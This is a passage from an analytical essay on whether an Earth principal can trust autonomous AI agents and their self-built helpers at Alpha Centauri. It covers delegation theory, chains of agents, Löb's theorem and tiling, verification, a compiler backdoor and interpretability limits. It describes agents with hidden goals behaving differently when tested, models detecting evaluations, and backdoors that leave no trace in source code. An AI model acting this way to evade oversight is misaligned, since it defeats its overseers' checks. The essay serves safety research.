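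Beyond these particular problems, Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal should prefer the agent's decision on every problem. If the two share the same values, the principal must have what they call total trust in the agent, a result they take from earlier work by Kevin Dorst and others. This means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal must come to expect at least t too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. When the principal learns what the agent believes and wants, it must come to agree with the agent's ranking of every pair of acts.

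The proof shows why so much agreement is necessary. Suppose there is one pair of acts that the principal would still rank differently. We can then construct a problem in which those two acts are the only options, and in which they differ only in the situations where the agent has exactly these beliefs and wants. The agent picks the wrong one, and nothing else in the problem makes up for it. A principal willing to hand over any problem would have to hand over this one as well, so a single disagreement is enough to rule out universal delegation. (The theorem assumes that the range of acts is rich enough for such problems to exist and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values.)

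If the principal knows what kind of problems the agent will face, their disagreement may never affect the agent's choices. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a principal who will face a bet on rain. A ticket costs between 0 and 1 and pays 1 if it rains. The principal puts the chance of rain at 50%. The agent will put it at either 60% or 40%, but the principal thinks the agent is so underconfident that rain is certain if the agent says 60% and sunshine is certain if it says 40%.

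If the ticket costs 0.45, the principal would buy it and expect to gain 0.05. The agent buys only when it is going to rain, for an expected gain of 0.275. If the ticket costs 0.90, neither buys. The principal would have bought if it had known that the agent put the chance of rain at 60%, so they do disagree. But delegating leaves the principal no worse off than deciding alone, at this or any other price. The two share the same values here and differ only in their beliefs, but a difference in values can also be harmless if the problems that would reveal it never arise.

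An agent choosing which of three surveyed asteroids to mine first faces a known class of problem, but an agent running a site for a century in a system nobody has visited could face almost any kind of problem.

### When one act is ruinous

Suppose Bob can also reach a sixth box, from which Alice loses 100 and Bob gains a private reward. If he faces each box equally often, her average falls from 1.9 to about −15. Herrmann and colleagues accept that extending an agent's reach can make things much worse, and their method can handle this box because Alice knows what is in it and how often Bob will face it. A principal rarely knows what the worst act available to a distant agent would do, or how often the agent will have the chance to do it.

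In the stale-information model, an agent with a bias of s reduces the principal's loss by 7.8 s² a year compared with orders from Earth. Suppose the agent could also release helpers that copy themselves without limit, causing a loss of 10,000 s². The agent's benefit disappears if the chance of such a release exceeds about 1 in 1,280 a year. To be 95% confident by testing alone that the chance is lower, the principal would have to watch the agent through more than 3,800 simulated years without seeing a release. This assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as it will at the site, which an agent with a hidden goal may not.

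Small yearly chances also add up, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year becomes nearly 10% over a century. And if the act would destroy the principal, the loss cannot properly be treated as finite, because no later gain could offset it.

In parts of their paper, Aghion and Tirole avoid the difficulty by assuming that full delegation is a bad idea, for instance because the agent could impose very bad decisions. They say that when both sides know in advance that a project is harmful, the best contract limits the agent by ruling out that project before the agent starts.

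In a laboratory game by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, such limits can help or hurt a manager, depending on how likely the manager's and worker's interests are to conflict. The worker knows which of four states holds, and the manager can let the worker choose among projects A, B and C or forbid some of them. In three of the states, both want the same project. In the fourth, the manager gets 120 from A, 80 from B and only 10 from C, which is the worker's favourite. If the fourth state has a probability of 40%, the manager's expected payoff is 60 with no limits, 70 with C forbidden and 64 with only A allowed. If its probability is 10%, forbidding C lowers the expected payoff from 85 to 65, because both often want C.

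Participants playing managers did tighten the limits as interests diverged. They also often kept the decision themselves and asked the worker for advice. This worked better than the simplest theory predicts, because workers almost always told the truth when interests coincided. A principal on Earth can also ask for advice, but even an honest answer describes the site as it was 4.4 years earlier.

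Limiting an agent's reach is particularly hard at an industrial site, because the site's purpose is to make new things. An agent launched with too little fuel to leave the system is confined only until it can make more by splitting ice into hydrogen and oxygen. If the principal gives the agent a list of forbidden machines, the list has to bind every helper as well, and a helper might design an unlisted machine that does the same job. A list also can't cover acts the principal never thought of, such as flooding the valley in the gold mine example.

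Limits might last longer if they rest on something the site cannot easily make. The principal could, for instance, ship 1,000 processors and leave a chip factory out of the plan. If the number of autonomous helpers doubled every year, they would use up the stock within ten years, and after that the site could add only simpler machines. Until someone at the site learned to make processors, this would cap the number of helpers that can plan and delegate, but it would also cap what the site could do for the principal.

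### Loss along a chain

Suppose an agent instructs a helper, which instructs another, until the principal's mandate has passed through five links. If each link has a 95% chance of keeping the mandate intact, and failures are independent, the mandate survives all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. With ten links the probability is 60%, and with twenty it is 36%. Each link would have to be about 99% reliable for a five-link chain to stay intact 95% of the time. At the site, a helper built in the tenth year could be ten links removed from the original agent.

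Correlated failures can help or hurt the principal, depending on what it needs. If one possible flaw determines whether all five links keep the mandate or none does, the chain holds 95% of the time, which is better than with independent failures if the principal needs every link to hold. Correlation is worse for a principal that has a hundred helpers working in parallel and can tolerate losing ten or twenty. If their failures are independent, it should expect to lose about five, and losing most of them is practically impossible, whereas a shared flaw creates a 5% chance of losing all hundred.

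A shared flaw also undermines checking. Suppose each link holds 95% of the time, and a separate inspector catches and repairs nine in ten failures. Each link then holds 99.5% of the time, and the chain of five holds 97.5% of the time. But an inspector with the same flaw as the agent it inspects sees nothing wrong and adds no protection.

Small biases also accumulate. In the toy model, suppose each helper aims a distance s away from what its own principal wanted. If the errors point in random directions, the expected loss after five links is 5 s², which is still lower than the loss under remote control from Earth. If they all point the same way, the third helper is 3 s from the target and loses 9 s², already slightly worse than remote control, and the fifth loses 25 s². Helpers with the same design and training are likely to err in the same direction.

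A principal may sometimes do better with a longer chain of agents. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models organisations whose members enjoy making decisions. Subordinates make more biased decisions, which favours adding layers of hierarchy, but superiors who lack information may refuse to delegate, which favours removing layers. An agent at the site that valued control for its own sake could therefore do damage by keeping decisions that its helpers were better placed to make.

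### Proposed rules for chains of AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose rules for such chains in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). In their view, delegation divides up a task but also transfers authority and determines who answers for the result.

An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that the sub-task needs. Software tokens could enforce this. A token might give read-only access to a single folder, and each agent further down the chain could add its own restrictions. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly, or monitoring flagged its behaviour, the system would cancel its tokens all along the chain. Some agents may be able to do a task but not to judge who else could do it, and they would need an outside verifier's approval before delegating.

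Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If nobody can, the agent splits the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test of a program. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A usually cannot inspect C's work. B inspects it instead and sends A a signed report of how it did so, along with B's own results. A then checks B's work and the report. This works only if A has reason to trust B as an inspector, and the paper suggests that a third party could certify B's methods.

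B would also answer to A for anything C does wrong, and then seek compensation from C. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. They also want agents to question ambiguous requests, because a slight misunderstanding can pass far down the chain if every agent relays instructions without examining them. They warn that heavy reliance on a few underlying models could make many agents fail together.

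Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments on this design, so it gives a principal no measured figure to replace the assumed 0.95 per link. They describe their additions to existing protocols as illustrative, and they find large gaps in the protocols that agents use now. MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, has no built-in way to grant access to only part of a tool's functions. A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, treats a task as finished once an agent marks it finished, and has no standard place for a chain of signatures.

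Many of the rules also rely on parties that the agent does not control. On Earth, a company's server can refuse an agent whose token doesn't cover the request, but at Alpha Centauri the agent builds the servers. The principal could send sealed hardware to check the tokens, which would help until the agent could open or replace it. A cancellation from Earth would arrive at least 8.8 years after the act that prompted it. At a liability firebreak, the agent could accept a liability that nobody can collect, or stop work and wait 8.8 years for an answer.

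## Proofs: can an agent establish that an equally capable agent will serve its goals?

The 95% figure for each link in a chain of agents was only an assumption. If the agent at Alpha Centauri could prove that its first helper would serve the principal's goals, and each helper could prove the same about the next, a chain of twenty links would be as reliable as a single link. Researchers have looked for such proofs since at least 2013, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They first found an obstacle in mathematical logic.

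### Trust without prediction

The most direct proof would list everything the helper will do and show that each act is good. But a principal that could write this list would not need an equally autonomous agent, because it could give the list to a much simpler machine as instructions.

We can sometimes be confident about a machine without such a list. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game. From this they could reasonably conclude that it was trying to win and would be good at it.

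Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated a requirement called the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), it requires a theory of trust to allow for an agent that cannot predict what another agent will do and so must rely on the other's general properties. The requirement matters even more if agents improve themselves. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, points out that such agents may far surpass human intelligence, so the initial agent has to reason well about later versions of itself.

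Researchers hope to prove a property called tiling. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them over time, in itself or in the agents it builds. The name comes from the way one tile repeats across a floor.

### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the main difficulty in 2013. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

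Suppose a parent agent acts only after it has proved that an act is safe, meaning that the act will either achieve its goal or change nothing important. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, T. The parent wants to build a child that follows the same rule and uses the same T. By inspecting the child's design, it can establish that

the child will do something only if T proves that it is safe.

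But before it builds the child, it needs to know that

the child will do something only if it is safe.

To get from the first statement to the second, the parent needs the principle that whatever T proves is true. Anyone who relies on T presumably believes this already. But the parent can use only what it can prove in T, and T cannot prove this principle about itself.

Let □P stand for "T proves P", and let ⊢ in front of a statement mean that T proves that statement. Löb's theorem applies to any such system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

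if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

In words, T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself.

The proof uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".

1. Suppose T proves L. T can then also prove that it proves L, because it can verify a proof it already has. Since L means "if T proves L, then P", T can put the two together and prove P.
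2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves that if it proves L, it proves P.
3. Now suppose T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then P".
4. That sentence is L. T has therefore proved L, and by step 1 it proves P.

In the example of the agent that can expose gold by flooding a valley, let P be the false statement "flooding the valley is safe". The parent wants to prove that if the child found a proof of P, P would be true. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this in T only if T also proves P, in which case the child would be permitted to flood the valley.

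The parent also can't prove that no proof of P exists. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that T doesn't prove P would show that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The parent can still approve any act for which it has found a proof itself. But to approve the child this way, it would have to find a proof for everything the child might do, which would require the list of possible acts that the Vingean principle rules out.

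### Three generations

The parent can avoid the obstacle by building a child that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ adds the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ adds the same principle about T₁.

Suppose the agent launched from Earth uses T₂. It can prove that a first helper restricted to T₁ is safe, because T₂ includes the principle that whatever T₁ proves is true. The first helper can do the same for a second helper restricted to T₀. T₀ has no such principle, so the second helper can't approve a third that reasons as well as it does.

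Starting with a higher system delays the end of the line but doesn't prevent it. If the first agent uses T₁₀₀, the line can continue for a hundred more generations. Some systems are above all those with a finite number, but an agent using one of them must still choose a particular lower system for its child, and any such descent ends after finitely many steps.

Each generation also loses some mathematical ability. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows new branches after each cut. The tree eventually dies, whatever cuts the player makes. T₀ can prove this for each particular height of tree, but unlike T₁, it can't prove the general statement for all heights.

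How much this matters depends on the plan. If each helper built one successor a year, starting at T₁₀₀ would be enough for a century. An agent that revised its own reasoning every day would use up a hundred levels in just over three months, but a million levels would last it about 2,700 years. A principal with a fixed plan might accept this limit. An agent meant to keep improving would have to give each new version slightly weaker reasoning for approving successors than the last one had.

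### Other ways round, and their costs

A looser test would count an act as acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves that it is acceptable by this same test. By definition, then, if T proves that an act is acceptable, it is acceptable. T can prove this implication for every act, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that every act is acceptable, including flooding the valley, without proving that any of them is safe.

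Another idea is to reverse the ladder, so that T₀ accepts proofs in T₁, T₁ accepts proofs in T₂, and so on without end. The simplest version fails because the systems differ only in their subscripts. T₀ can prove that raising every subscript by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ therefore accepts its own proofs, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the ladder by adding the condition, at each step, that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. T₀ can prove this for any particular n but not for all n, so it can no longer move all its proofs up a level. The repaired ladder is consistent, and an agent can build successors indefinitely without their reasoning falling below a fixed standard. But every agent on the ladder reaches the strange conclusion that some n does encode such a proof, and therefore that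 set theory is inconsistent.

A third approach introduces an unknown number, k. If k is greater than zero, the agent may accept its child's proofs, with k reduced by one in the conclusion. From outside the system, we can see that k, and therefore the number of agents in the line, could be as large as we like. But the agent can't prove that k is greater than zero, and it isn't clear what it would mean for an agent to believe in such a number.

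These constructions show that Löb's theorem does not rule out tiling for agents that reason by proof, but neither the repaired ladder nor the unknown k is a plausible way for a real agent to think.

A more practical remedy would be to require a proof with each change a program makes to itself. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) that this requirement makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system, even though the system can rewrite itself. Amin thinks progress in verification and large language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

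Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here as long as a fixed checker verifies each proof before the change takes effect. It is an obstacle if a change would replace the checker with an equally strong one, or let a helper make decisions based on proofs the checker never receives. A helper at Alpha Centauri could send each proof to Earth, but it would wait 8.8 years for each approval.

### Reasoning with probabilities

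Löb's theorem is about proofs, but a real agent would have to act on many beliefs it cannot prove. Stuart Armstrong observed in *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013) that the obstacle does not apply to an agent that reasons with probabilities.

Self-reference also causes trouble with probabilities, but it is easier to handle there. Consider the sentence "the probability I assign to this sentence is below 30%". The sentence is false if an agent assigns it 30% or more, and true if the agent assigns it less. An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not consistently assign the sentence any probability. Paul Christiano and others therefore proposed that an agent should know its probabilities only to within a margin, which can be as small as we like. The agent can then assign the sentence almost exactly 30%, and think there is about a 30% chance that its exact figure is slightly lower.

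The same margins break the proof of Löb's theorem. In step 1, a system that proves L can also prove that it proves L. But an agent that is nearly certain of L knows only approximately how certain it is, and with these small errors the later steps no longer follow from the earlier ones.

A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed to Christiano's result that there are consistent ways of assigning probabilities with this limited self-knowledge. Any of them would violate a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, so no other proof of such a theorem can work for them either. This removes an obstacle to tiling but doesn't show that any agent tiles, and Demski and colleagues add that no real computer could run the system Christiano and others proposed.

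### Trust as having no wish to modify

Demski and colleagues tried to supply the missing positive result. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent when given the opportunity. The second agent may be the first at a later time. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are possible.

The definition is meant to apply widely. A person who trusted an AI in this sense would see no reason to want its decisions made differently. An AI that trusted people in this sense would not interfere when they tried to alter it or shut it down.

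The definition is weaker than everyday trust in one way. A builder might think its helper was the best it could make, and so not want to modify it, but still expect it to fail half the time.

Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, to prove that an agent trusts its later self. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent would refuse after seeing heads, because paying can then only lose it money. Before the flip, it would therefore want to modify itself so that it would pay. A UDT agent would pay after heads, so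 it has no need to modify itself. Its policy can prescribe a different act for each observation, but the agent compares policies using its original probabilities.

### A short proof for UDT 1.1

In UDT 1.1, the agent compares complete policies, each of which specifies an act for every possible observation, and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Some policies include self-modification. For example, a policy might have the site agent rewrite its controller on day 100 so that the controller later closes a valve at a lower pressure.

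For each self-modifying policy m, there is a policy eff(m) that produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. In this example, the agent leaves its controller alone and closes the valve at the lower pressure anyway. Demski and colleagues assume policy fairness, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Then

U(m) = U(eff(m)),

where U is expected utility. Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by an equally good policy without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. That is the whole proof.

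Some assumption about fairness is necessary, because otherwise the world could punish agents for not modifying themselves. Demski and colleagues consider it fair for an agent to lose out for walking east, which it can avoid, but unfair for it to lose out because its program is written in C++ instead of Python. Real sites would not always be fair in this sense. If power were scarce, an agent that rewrote itself to run on half the electricity would gain an advantage it could not get through its outward behaviour alone.

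The theorem also doesn't determine which of two policies the agent will choose if they are equally good by its standards and only one of them removes a safeguard.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result. The agent chooses everything in a single calculation, so there is no later decision for it to trust. The calculation is also too large to carry out, because two available acts for each of 300 possible observations give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ policies, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

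### What UDT 1.0 has to assume

An earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one act at a time and may be uncertain about what it will choose in other situations. This fits the Vingean principle better, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself.

Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows in advance that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, it values red at 5q dollars and green at 10(1 − q) dollars. It therefore presses red whenever q is above 2/3, even though pressing green both times would pay twice as much as pressing red both times. The agent would have reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

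Demski and colleagues exclude cases like this by assuming policy coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in it must also look at least as good as the act the agent would choose in that situation. In the button example, always pressing green is better overall than always pressing red, but pressing green may look worse on each occasion, so the assumption fails.

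Together with policy fairness, this gives a second theorem, that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers an act that modifies itself. Suppose it did after some observation. By policy fairness, the version of its policy with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification is just as good overall. By policy coordination, the act this version prescribes after the same observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying act. This act doesn't modify the agent, so the agent can't strictly prefer the self-modifying one.

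The proof works, but assuming policy coordination comes close to assuming the conclusion. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". The agent trusts itself because they assume it thinks its own decisions are good. They had hoped to derive this from how it makes decisions.

Their third theorem goes further, because the agent needs to know only that its later acts will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, not what those acts will be. But each self-modification may change only one later choice and may not cause further self-modifications. The proof also relies on a finer version of fairness and another assumption about coordination. Demski and colleagues expect that the limit on self-modification can be relaxed considerably, but not entirely. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change is, because some of the consequences are always still to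 come.

The assumption they find most troubling is that the agent must know exactly how good its best later choice will be, or else overestimate it, before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". They present all the results as preliminary sketches.

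### Is the obstacle misconceived?

Some critics think the Löbian obstacle comes from a badly posed problem. People predict their own behaviour well enough to make plans without first proving that they reason soundly. Programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no general method can settle such questions for every program.

Another objection is that the obstacle depends on a standard of trust so strict that an agent can't fully trust even itself. An agent that took this standard seriously would waste its time second-guessing its own conclusions. On this view, a parent can accept its child's results as they come in if the child's reasoning is in fact sound, without having to prove that it is.

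The reply is that the parent has to decide whether to delegate before it sees any results. If it acts only on proof, it won't build the child until it can prove that the child will act well. The critics are right that an agent need not base every decision on proof, and dropping that requirement is a legitimate response to the obstacle. But the parent then needs another good reason to rely on the child, and the critics' examples don't provide one for an agent at another star.

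Limited time and memory don't remove the obstacle either. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded resources.

Defenders of the research also argue that ordinary judgement is too unreliable for long series of changes. If the workforce at Alpha Centauri doubles every year, it passes a billion in thirty years. For a 99% chance that every helper is loyal, each helper's chance of failure would have to be about 1 in 100 billion, assuming failures are independent. Nobody can be that confident in a design just by inspecting it. A formal proof might provide that confidence, but only if its premises about the hardware and the surroundings are equally certain, and those premises come from ordinary measurement and judgement.

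A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski's post about this research, suggests avoiding the obstacle by assuming a "fixed meta level". Part of the learning algorithm would never change, but the AI it produces could still become very powerful. The commenter expects this to make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI has desirable properties. It would help a distant principal only as long as the agent left the fixed part alone and included it in every helper. An agent that can design its own machines could change or omit that part, so the principal would already need some reason to think it won't.

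### From ideal agents to real ones

The agents in these theorems have explicit probabilities and a precise utility function, and in the third theorem they also reason about their own decision procedure. Trained networks are very different. In a reply on a page of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, a defender of MIRI's work agreed that advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic, but argued that any general AI will still have to deal with uncertainty about things it lacks the time or ability to deduce. A theory of how to do this well could make it easier to design systems that people understand. That is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't give a principal grounds to trust an existing agent.

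Current systems that rewrite themselves are built without such a theory. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) discusses coding agents that edit their own code and branch into many variants. Earlier methods extend the branches that score best on programming tests, but Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for further self-improvement. If test scores are an unreliable guide even to later programming ability, a principal should be wary of using them to judge whether an agent's descendants will be loyal.

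The proofs also concern one agent at different times, with one set of initial probabilities and one utility function. The definition of trust covers separate agents, but the theorems would apply to a builder and its helper only if the two had the same utility function, initial probabilities and decision rule, and if we treated the helper's acts as later choices of the builder. This is most plausible for exact copies, because the theory counts memory as part of what an agent observes. Even then, two copies on different moons could face their own version of the red and green buttons. People on Earth are even further from meeting the conditions, because they have no precise utility function to share.

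Demski's more recent work is closer to the principal's problem. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a project with two logical inductors, idealised reasoners that revise their probabilities for mathematical statements as they compute. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other the progress of AI. Demski wants to know when the first should trust the second. In this project, Demski gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and tries to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies.

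A tiling theorem would also protect only against changes the agent chooses. It would not prevent goal drift from radiation damage or from unforeseen effects of retraining on local ores.

The theorems also don't depend on what the agent's utility function rewards. If training had left an agent wanting high readings from the metal sensor instead of metal, the agent could still satisfy every assumption. It would then not want to change its own goal or, if the result extended to its helpers, theirs. In this case, tiling would leave the principal worse off, because the agent would preserve the mistake for as long as the site lasted.

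## What inspecting and copying code can guarantee

A principal on Earth can search its agent's entire code for faults until the day of launch, whereas an employer cannot read an employee's mind. The principal can also have the agent put an exact copy of that code into every helper.

### A flaw that leaves no trace in the source

Reading a program's source is of little use if the binary, the machine code that a compiler makes from it, does something else. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed how to make the two differ permanently. He started from the fact that the C compiler was itself written in C, so each version of the compiler translated the next.

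His harmless example is a new symbol for the vertical tab character. The old compiler doesn't recognise the symbol, so the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the new compiler's source. Once the new compiler is running, the programmer can replace the 11 with the symbol. The number is gone from the source, but every later compiler still translates the symbol to 11, because each gets the number from the binary that compiled it.

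A back door can travel the same way:

1. Thompson changed the compiler's source so that it recognised the Unix login program and added code to it that accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added a second change, which recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both changes into it.
3. He compiled this version once, installed the binary, and removed both changes from the source.

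The source of both programs is now clean, but whoever recompiles them gets the back door again. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could carry the same kind of flaw, and that such flaws are harder to detect at lower levels.

By this standard, writing an agent's program is not enough to justify trusting it, since few developers also made their own compiler and processor. At Alpha Centauri, the agent will build the machines that compile its helpers' programs, so a principal could approve every line of a helper's source code before launch and still not know what the helper runs.

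*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a check that Henry Spencer had sketched in 1998. In the simplest case, a compiler's supplier says that its binary, A, was made by compiling the published source with the same compiler. The inspector first compiles that source with an unrelated compiler. The resulting binary, B, will differ from A because the two compilers translate differently, but if both translations are faithful, A and B must give the same output for the same input. The inspector then uses B to compile the source again. If A is a faithful translation of the source, this second result is identical to A, bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trick, the two differ, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick.

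The unrelated compiler can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this one job. The compiler under test must always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers. They included the large industrial compiler GCC and a small compiler that someone had corrupted on purpose, which the check caught.

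A match shows that the binary does what the source code specifies. Someone still has to read the source to find out whether it is harmless, but that is far easier than reading the binary. The comparison is best done on Earth, because an agent at the site could supply both compilers.

Developers could try something similar with a trained network by repeating the training on different hardware and comparing the weights. This would take as much computation as the original training, and it would fail if the two machines rounded a single number differently. A match would show that the weights came from the data the developers said they used. But unlike a compiler's binary, the weights would still have no readable source.

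### What no inspector can decide

Even if the principal has the true code, no tool can determine for every program whether it will ever open a certain vent. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953. His theorem covers every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

To see why, suppose we take any program, Q, that has nothing to do with the vent, and write a new program that runs Q and then opens the vent. The new program opens the vent only if Q finishes. A tool that could always determine whether a program opens the vent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that.

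Unlike Löb's theorem, which limits what an agent can prove about reasoning like its own, Rice's theorem limits what anyone can decide about programs in general. But it applies to a tool that must give a correct "yes" or "no" for every program. A principal can choose which programs to accept, so it can use a tool that returns "yes", "no" or "can't tell" and reject every program in the last group.

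Programmers can also write programs in ways that make their properties easy to prove. If every command to the vent passes through ten lines of code that discard it whenever the pressure is above a limit, an inspector can check those ten lines and ignore the rest. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a much larger, machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof is about 200,000 lines long.

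A small, proven program of this kind could control an unreadable planner's access to the vent. Its guarantee about that vent would hold only as long as the planner had no other way to reach it. An agent that builds machinery could also build another vent, which the guarantee would not cover.

The main obstacle to checking a trained network is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. A network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so in principle we could try every input. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments that reads only 1,000 of them at a time has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Once the network runs in a loop, keeps notes and writes its own programs, Rice's theorem applies to those programs too.

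### Reading trained weights in 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained network. Many researchers in the field study activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a particular input. A common method is to train a simpler network to rebuild these activations from features that people can label, such as "chemical formulas", and then trace how the features influence one another.

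*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what such methods can do for safety. The methods explain only part of what a network does. If an analysis covered 30% of the computation and found no sign of deception, deception could still be in the other 70%. Researchers usually cannot tell what percentage they have covered. The simpler network may also produce the same numbers by a different computation, in which case its features describe its own computation rather than the original's.

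Careful explanations of how a network works can still be incomplete. One team worked out how small toy networks had learned a type of algebra, a second argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both had missed something. For a language model with 9 billion weights, training one of the more detailed interpretability tools can take thousands of hours of processor time, and doing so for the largest models is not yet feasible. Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence and cannot guarantee safety by itself.

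Having a language model read the weights might be simpler. Takehi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify the game that a small network had been trained to play, and could repair a failing control network by editing 3.5% of its weights. But it could not identify from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, or too eager to agree with its users. It succeeded when it was also shown which words each model attended to. Checking an agent's loyalty is more like detecting sycophancy than identifying a game.

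In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. The model received every weight as text and had no tools. It did the local arithmetic well. For example, it correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates. It was much worse at interpreting the numbers. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs, and labelled an output "frog" although it was favoured by a feature that responded most to trees.

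One of Ahmed's controls suggests why. CIFAR-10, a well-known image dataset, lists its ten classes in a standard order. When Ahmed changed the order, the model still found which four outputs belonged together, but it labeled them as if the order were unchanged. Most of these results come from single runs. They fit a reader that calculates accurately near the network's edges and fills in the rest from familiar datasets. Such a reader would be a poor guide to an agent that had spent thirty years learning from an unfamiliar star system.

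Another approach translates activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to put an activation into words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description. These descriptions indicated that Claude took 26% of the problems on a standard programming test to be part of an evaluation, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. If a model can tell tests from real work, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave at the site. But the descriptions can be wrong. Some mention phrases that never appeared in the conversation, and a false statement about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch.

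### Copying without mistakes

The principal wants whatever it has established about its agent's code to hold for the helpers too. Digital copying can make drift from copying errors, similar to the mutations that occur when living things reproduce, negligible even over a long line of copied machines.

An agent with 500 billion weights of 16 bits each occupies 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. Suppose each bit has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of being wrong after copying. The expected number of errors in a copy is

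8 × 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.008,

so about one copy in 125 has a wrong bit. In a line of twenty copies, each made from the one before, the expected number is 0.16.

Now suppose the site keeps three independent stores and settles each bit by majority vote. A bit comes out wrong only if at least two stores have it wrong, and there are three ways to choose the two. The expected number of errors becomes

8 × 10¹² × 3 × (10⁻¹⁵)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

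If a billion helpers each received a copy made this way, the expected number of wrong bits across all the copies would be about 0.00000002.

Stored bits also decay. Suppose each bit in each store has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year, and the site compares and repairs the stores annually. Three stores are too few, because about 24 wrong bits would survive the vote every year. With five stores, the expected number is about 80 in a million years, and with seven it is about 0.0003 over the same period.

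These figures depend on the stores failing independently. A burst of radiation could damage several at once, and a fault in the repair program could damage all of them. The site can reduce the risk by keeping the stores far apart and recording a short digital fingerprint of the original, which a damaged copy would almost certainly not match.

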